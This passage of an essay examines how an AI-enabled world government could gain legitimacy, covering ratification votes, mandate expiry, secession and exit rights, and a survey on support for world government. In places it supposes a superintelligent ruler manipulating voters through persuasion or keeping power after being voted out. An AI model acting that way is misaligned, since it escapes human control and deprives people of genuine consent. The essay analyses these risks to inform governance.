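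Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, argues that even a perfectly benevolent AI could face a crisis of legitimacy, because people care about who authorised it as well as how well it governs. He uses "legitimacy" in Weber's sense, to mean people's belief that a ruler has the right to rule, and thinks that familiar institutions, reasons people can understand, and a real chance to appeal would encourage that belief. But a ruler with superhuman powers of persuasion might produce the belief without any of these. *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes how AI can help politicians manipulate voters through targeted messages, deepfakes and disinformation. Honest persuasion can be powerful too, as in an experiment cited by Revel and Pénigaud in which conversations with an AI lastingly weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories.

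The authority wouldn't have to persuade very many people to decide the result. If a ratification passed by 58 per cent to 42, it would have failed had one in seven of its supporters voted no, so winning over that many would have been enough.

The philosopher Bernard Williams proposed that people's acceptance of a justification doesn't count in a ruler's favour if the ruler's own power produced that acceptance. Every state that teaches civics would fail this test if it were applied too strictly. In a more practical version, approval counts if people would still approve after learning how they had come to. A voter who changed her mind after an open debate could still approve after learning this, but one whose AI tutor had spent ten years steering her towards approval might not.

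A later vote could make a world government with a bad origin more legitimate, but only if the government had little influence over the vote. To limit that influence, people could count paper ballots by hand, independent AIs could help opponents make their case, and investigators could publish what the ruling AI had told voters in private conversations. These safeguards wouldn't help much if one system had educated everyone since childhood, so the first vote should come within a few years, while most adults still remember living under another government.

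The mandate should also expire unless people renew it. Roman dictators had a six-month limit, and Rost recounts that Cincinnatus resigned after sixteen days, once he had dealt with the emergency. But the Senate and his fellow citizens expected him to step down, and a superintelligence might not need to care what anyone expected. If people voted against renewal, it would have to give up power it could still keep, and they might not know whether it would step down until they voted it out.

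## How the imagined worlds compare and how those who refuse fare

Few of the authorities in these hopeful futures face a vote that could remove them. The table compares ten of them, from the Chicago draft of 1948 to proposals of 2026, on five questions.

| Authority | Who founded it? | Who agreed to it? | How does it decide? | Who can change or remove it? | Who can refuse it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
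| Chicago draft | Governments, in the people's name | Nobody yet | Elected bodies and courts | Two-thirds of Council, Tribunal and Convention | States before joining, none afterwards |
| Asimov's Machines | Unclear, though a company built them | Nobody, though managers obey | The Machines judge what is good for humanity | Nobody | Nobody, and opponents lose their posts |
| Banks's Culture | Rebel ships, habitats and several peoples | The founding peoples | Votes, which the Minds carry out | Its voters, if the Minds cooperate | Individuals and whole factions |
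| Core Central | Not stated | Every government, under pressure | An AI looks for fair outcomes | An agency that the AI created, within limits | Governments, at a rising cost |
| AI 2027's hopeful ending | A committee and two AIs | Governments, some of which the AIs helped into power | Committee orders and a secret treaty | Perhaps Congress, but nobody can change the treaty | Not stated |
| Plan A | The US and China | Those two, then most other governments | Bargaining weighted by clout | The same two, until the AIs take over enforcement | States until about 2040, if they accept the losses |
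| Democratic AGI coalition | Nine governments | Those nine | Votes in proportion to equity | Two-thirds of the votes and of the founders | Any state, if it gives up AI-related trade |
| UniGov | A wizard | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Nobody, though people can change communities |
| Nightwatchmen | Not stated | Not stated | AIs apply a universal code | Unnamed "legitimate authorities" | Nobody |
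| Extrapolated volition | Programmers | Nobody, since an AI predicts agreement | Humanity's predicted wishes | The same predicted wishes | Nobody |

These works usually describe how a world government enforces its rules in more detail than how it is founded. AI 2027 explains how treaty-abiding chips replace the old ones, but covers the founding of its world government in one sentence. Forethought specifies the nightwatchman's powers but calls the proposal "a platform on which many different governance systems could be built". Treating enforcement separately is reasonable, since many constitutions could share one method of enforcement, although a tyrant's constitution could also use it.

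One reason for the imbalance may be that an engineer can work out how to make a chip reject an order without settling who is entitled to give it. Forecasters, unlike advocates, also have no duty to make the events they describe legitimate. The AI Futures Project, for example, says it hopes the events of *AI 2027* never happen. Its later plan is a recommendation, yet the LessWrong critic in *AI 2040* couldn't tell whether the influence of many democracies in the Consortium was a prediction or a hope. He pointed out that China would object to being outvoted.

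Forethought's coalition is the clearest exception, because Forethought describes how it might begin. Campaigners would persuade the United States to open talks, a few other democracies would band together beforehand to bargain with it, and the resulting group would invite everyone else to join. Banks is another exception, because he says more about how the Culture began than about how it keeps order. Yudkowsky says much more about how his AI would reach decisions than about how it would impose them.

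The Culture and the coalition have the clearest founding consent, but both leave most others outside. The Culture is one civilisation among dozens, and the coalition starts with nine countries. The authorities that cover everyone use pressure or deception to do so, or give nobody a choice. The Chicago draft avoided this problem only because no government adopted it. Where states can refuse to join, as under Core Central and Plan A, they tend to lose that option later.

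### Who is refusing

Proposals that consider refusal at all usually consider refusal by a state, which has a government that can vote no, diplomats who can explain why, and perhaps an army.

A people without a state has no such means of refusing. The Kurds, who number at least 30 million, live mainly in Turkey, Iran, Iraq and Syria and are a minority in each. If all four governments joined a world authority, there would be a record of each government's consent but none of whether the Kurds agreed. Kurds who wanted to join could not do so if all four stayed out. Forethought's draft treaty has the same gap, because it grants good standing and its benefits to countries.

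A minority can also dissent within a state that has agreed to join. In 1972, 63 per cent of Danish voters chose to join the European Communities, but about 70 per cent of voters in Greenland, then governed as part of Denmark, voted against joining. Greenland joined anyway. It later gained home rule, voted narrowly to leave, and left in 1985 while Denmark stayed. The Chicago draft's Tribune of the People could have argued Greenland's case against a world government but could not have offered it a way to leave.

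### Leaving a state and leaving the only authority

Philosophers disagree about when a group may secede without its government's permission. Even if leaving is morally permissible, the group may not have a full right to leave. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Secession* explains that only a full right obliges others not to interfere. Moral permissibility alone would therefore give a group very little protection against an authority that could stop anyone from leaving.

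Allen Buchanan treats secession as a last resort, much like revolution. On his remedial theory, a group gains the right to secede unilaterally only if its state has committed a grave injustice, such as large-scale violations of human rights, unjust annexation, or persistent breaches of an agreement on self-government. The Baltic republics qualified in 1991 because the Soviet Union had annexed them. The theory gives states an incentive to govern justly, since a just state keeps its territory. *Secession as a remedial right* (2007) agrees that nations may secede unilaterally only as a remedy, but argues that they have a general right to self-determination, which they can exercise inside a larger state.

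Choice theories allow a region to secede even if it has suffered no injustice. In Christopher Wellman's version, a region may leave if most of its residents vote to go and both the new state and the one they leave would be able to function. Critics worry that rich regions would abandon poor ones. Wellman compares secession to a divorce, in which the richer spouse may leave but has to keep paying. According to the encyclopedia, however, courts can enforce such payments between spouses, while no comparable body could collect them from a new country.

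The encyclopedia argues that what a group must show before it secedes depends on the risk of war. Norway left Sweden peacefully in 1905, and it would have been unreasonable to require the Norwegians to prove beforehand that they had suffered. Croatia's departure from Yugoslavia set off a war that observers could have foreseen, and in such a case a majority vote isn't enough to justify leaving. If a secession were likely to start a nuclear war, even extreme injustice might not justify it.

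A world authority would make it safer to leave a member state. It could prevent a war over the new border and make a rich region keep paying its former neighbours. Catalonia could become a separate member after a vote, and choice theories of secession would look more reasonable than they do now.

Leaving the authority itself would be much harder to justify. If it exists to keep anyone on Earth from building a certain weapon, one territory without inspectors could make it fail. Even Wellman's permissive theory would then give nobody a right to leave, because of its last condition. Buchanan's theory might still protect victims of grave injustice, but somebody has to judge whether an injustice has occurred. In 1971 Indian troops helped Bangladesh break away from Pakistan, whose army had killed civilians there on a vast scale, and most governments soon recognised the new state. Under a single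 authority, there would be no other governments to help or recognise a breakaway territory, and the authority would judge claims of injustice against itself.

Much therefore depends on how many subjects the authority covers. It could let a region run its own schools, taxes and courts while still inspecting its laboratories. This resembles the encyclopedia's advice to offer self-government short of independence in high-risk cases. Greenland's exit was also partial, since it stayed in Denmark and NATO.

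Any exit also creates new dissenters. If a region votes 60 to 40 to leave, the 40 percent who voted to stay have to leave with it. Lister argues that certain leading theories of secession would make population transfers almost inevitable in practice, though their proponents don't want them. Setting aside one territory for everyone who rejects a world authority would repeat the problem on a larger scale, because objectors would have to leave home and the territory's existing residents would have to make room.

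### Benefits, guarantees and a way out

Authors who consider refusers propose offering them wealth and technology, a promise to leave them alone, or freedom to go. All of these offers are hard to rely on because the stronger side may later need nothing from the weaker one.

Material benefits are the easiest to deliver. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* cites the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries without nuclear weapons agreed not to build them and, as a kind of compensation, could use nuclear power. Forethought's bargain is similar, but only members of its project have a guaranteed right to buy the most advanced chips. Other countries in good standing would depend on access to models that the project could cut off overnight, whereas a power station or hospital on a country's own soil would keep working after a quarrel. Forethought's treaty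 does treat decisions about a country's standing as major ones, so the United States couldn't revoke it alone.

Benefits are most credible when the recipient owns them outright and receives them early. Even then, they don't amount to consent from someone who turns them down, just as a farmer who refuses a generous price for her land still owns it.

A guarantee of sovereignty is harder to make credible. In 1994 Ukraine agreed to give up the nuclear weapons on its territory, and Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect its borders. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022. Powerful rulers have sometimes made their promises believable by giving up some power. English governments could borrow far more after 1688, when Parliament gained firmer control of the taxes that repaid the loans. But those governments needed lenders, and the owner of a superintelligence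 might not need anything from anyone else.

The assurances that Forethought wants for outsiders would therefore have to take effect before the project became dominant. Suppose six outside countries and the nine founders each held part of the encrypted model, and decrypting it required ten of the fifteen holders. The founders would then need at least one outsider to unlock it. This would give outsiders some power, but only over a model that was still locked. A copy already running could help build a successor that had no outside keyholders.

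A guarantee of sovereignty also protects the refusing government better than the people under it. If a dictator keeps his country out of the world government, a promise not to interfere leaves his subjects under his rule. They may need the freedom to emigrate more than he needs the guarantee.

Freedom to leave requires somewhere to go and the means to live there. The Culture's Peace Faction had both, because it kept its ships and habitats. A state that left a world authority would need its own energy, computers and AI, which are also what the authority would fear most. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets members withdraw on three months' notice. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006. A world authority would therefore have good reason to keep inspecting states that left, but it could limit them to weapons inspections and let them keep older AI models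 on machines they controlled.

Buchanan points out that an exit clause can also persuade cautious states to join. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that members would threaten to leave to get their way. Buchanan answers that a constitution can require large majorities and waiting periods before a member leaves. Ethiopia's constitution includes a right to secede with such requirements, but that did not prevent the 2020–2022 war between its government and the Tigray region. A court or an outside power must uphold such a clause, and a world authority would have to accept a court that could rule against it.

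### What people tell a survey

Many people might not refuse a world government. *Who on Earth Wants a World Government, What Kind, and Why?* (Ghassim and Pauli, 2024) reports experiments from 2017 to 2021 with more than 42,000 people in 17 countries, which together hold 54 per cent of the world's population. The countries include China, India, Russia, Egypt, Kenya, France and the United States.

Farsan Ghassim and Markus Pauli randomly assigned respondents to different descriptions of a world government. One group read about a world government with no further details. Others read that it would be democratic, with "free and fair elections or other ways of citizen participation", or that it would have the right and power to deal with global issues such as climate change, poverty and peace, while national governments kept control of everything else. Some read a combination of the two, and in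 2021 some read versions about COVID-19. Respondents answered on a six-point scale with no neutral option.

| World government | Support, each country counting equally | Support, weighted by population |
|---|---|---|
| No description | 48% | 58% |
| Democratic | 67% | 71% |
| For global issues | 66% | 69% |
| For COVID-19 | 64% | 69% |
| Democratic and for global issues | 69% | 72% |
| Democratic and for COVID-19 | 72% | 74% |

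The random assignment makes this strong evidence that design matters. Adding democracy raised support by 19 points when countries counted equally. The last version's small lead is less reliable, because the COVID-19 questions went to only ten countries. Those ten excluded the United States, Russia and Argentina, where support for a democratic government for global issues was lowest. China and India together make up about two-thirds of the weight in most of the population-weighted figures, although only about 2,300 people took part in the two countries.

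The United States was the only country where majorities opposed every version, from 55 per cent against a democratic government for global issues to 70 per cent against a world government with no description. About 31 per cent of the American sample skipped the question, compared with 1 per cent or less everywhere except Britain, where the survey offered a "don't know" option. If the Americans who skipped it were spread evenly among the versions, only about three in ten of the American sample backed the most popular one. Wording may explain part of the opposition, since Ghassim and Pauli cite other surveys in which most Americans supported a "supranational organization" that could make binding decisions on global problems.

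Respondents might have given the answer that sounded generous. *Public International Redistribution in High Income Countries* (2025) describes a test for this bias in support for a related idea, a global climate scheme that would cost rich countries money. The researchers used a list experiment, in which people say only how many items on a list they support and so can hide their view of any one item. They found no sign of exaggeration in the United States and four western European countries. There is more doubt about how much people want the change. Ghassim's *Perceptions of a Global Democratic Deficit* found that most people in 17 countries don't consider current global governance highly undemocratic.

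The survey is evidence against the claim that humanity would never accept a world government. It is also better evidence of hypothetical consent than a philosopher's guess, though the questions didn't mention taxes, disarmament or what would happen to a country that disobeyed. Respondents who ticked "support" didn't authorise anything, so the survey doesn't show actual consent. Opinions can change once a real proposal and an organised opposition appear. About 60 per cent of Australians told pollsters in 2022 that they favoured an Indigenous advisory body to Parliament, but only 40 per cent voted for it in the referendum of October 2023.

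A majority in a survey also doesn't settle what an authority may do to the minority. If 72 per cent of the world's adults supported a world government, about 1.6 billion would still oppose it, and the survey had no question about whether the majority could bind them.

In Ghassim and Pauli's survey, support for a world government tended to be higher in poorer, weaker and less free countries, which would have little say in most of the AI plans. At least three-quarters of respondents in Egypt, India, Indonesia and Kenya supported a democratic world government for global issues, but none of those countries is a founder of Plan A or of Forethought's coalition. Ghassim and Pauli did not ask about a world government run by an American committee, two great powers or a machine.
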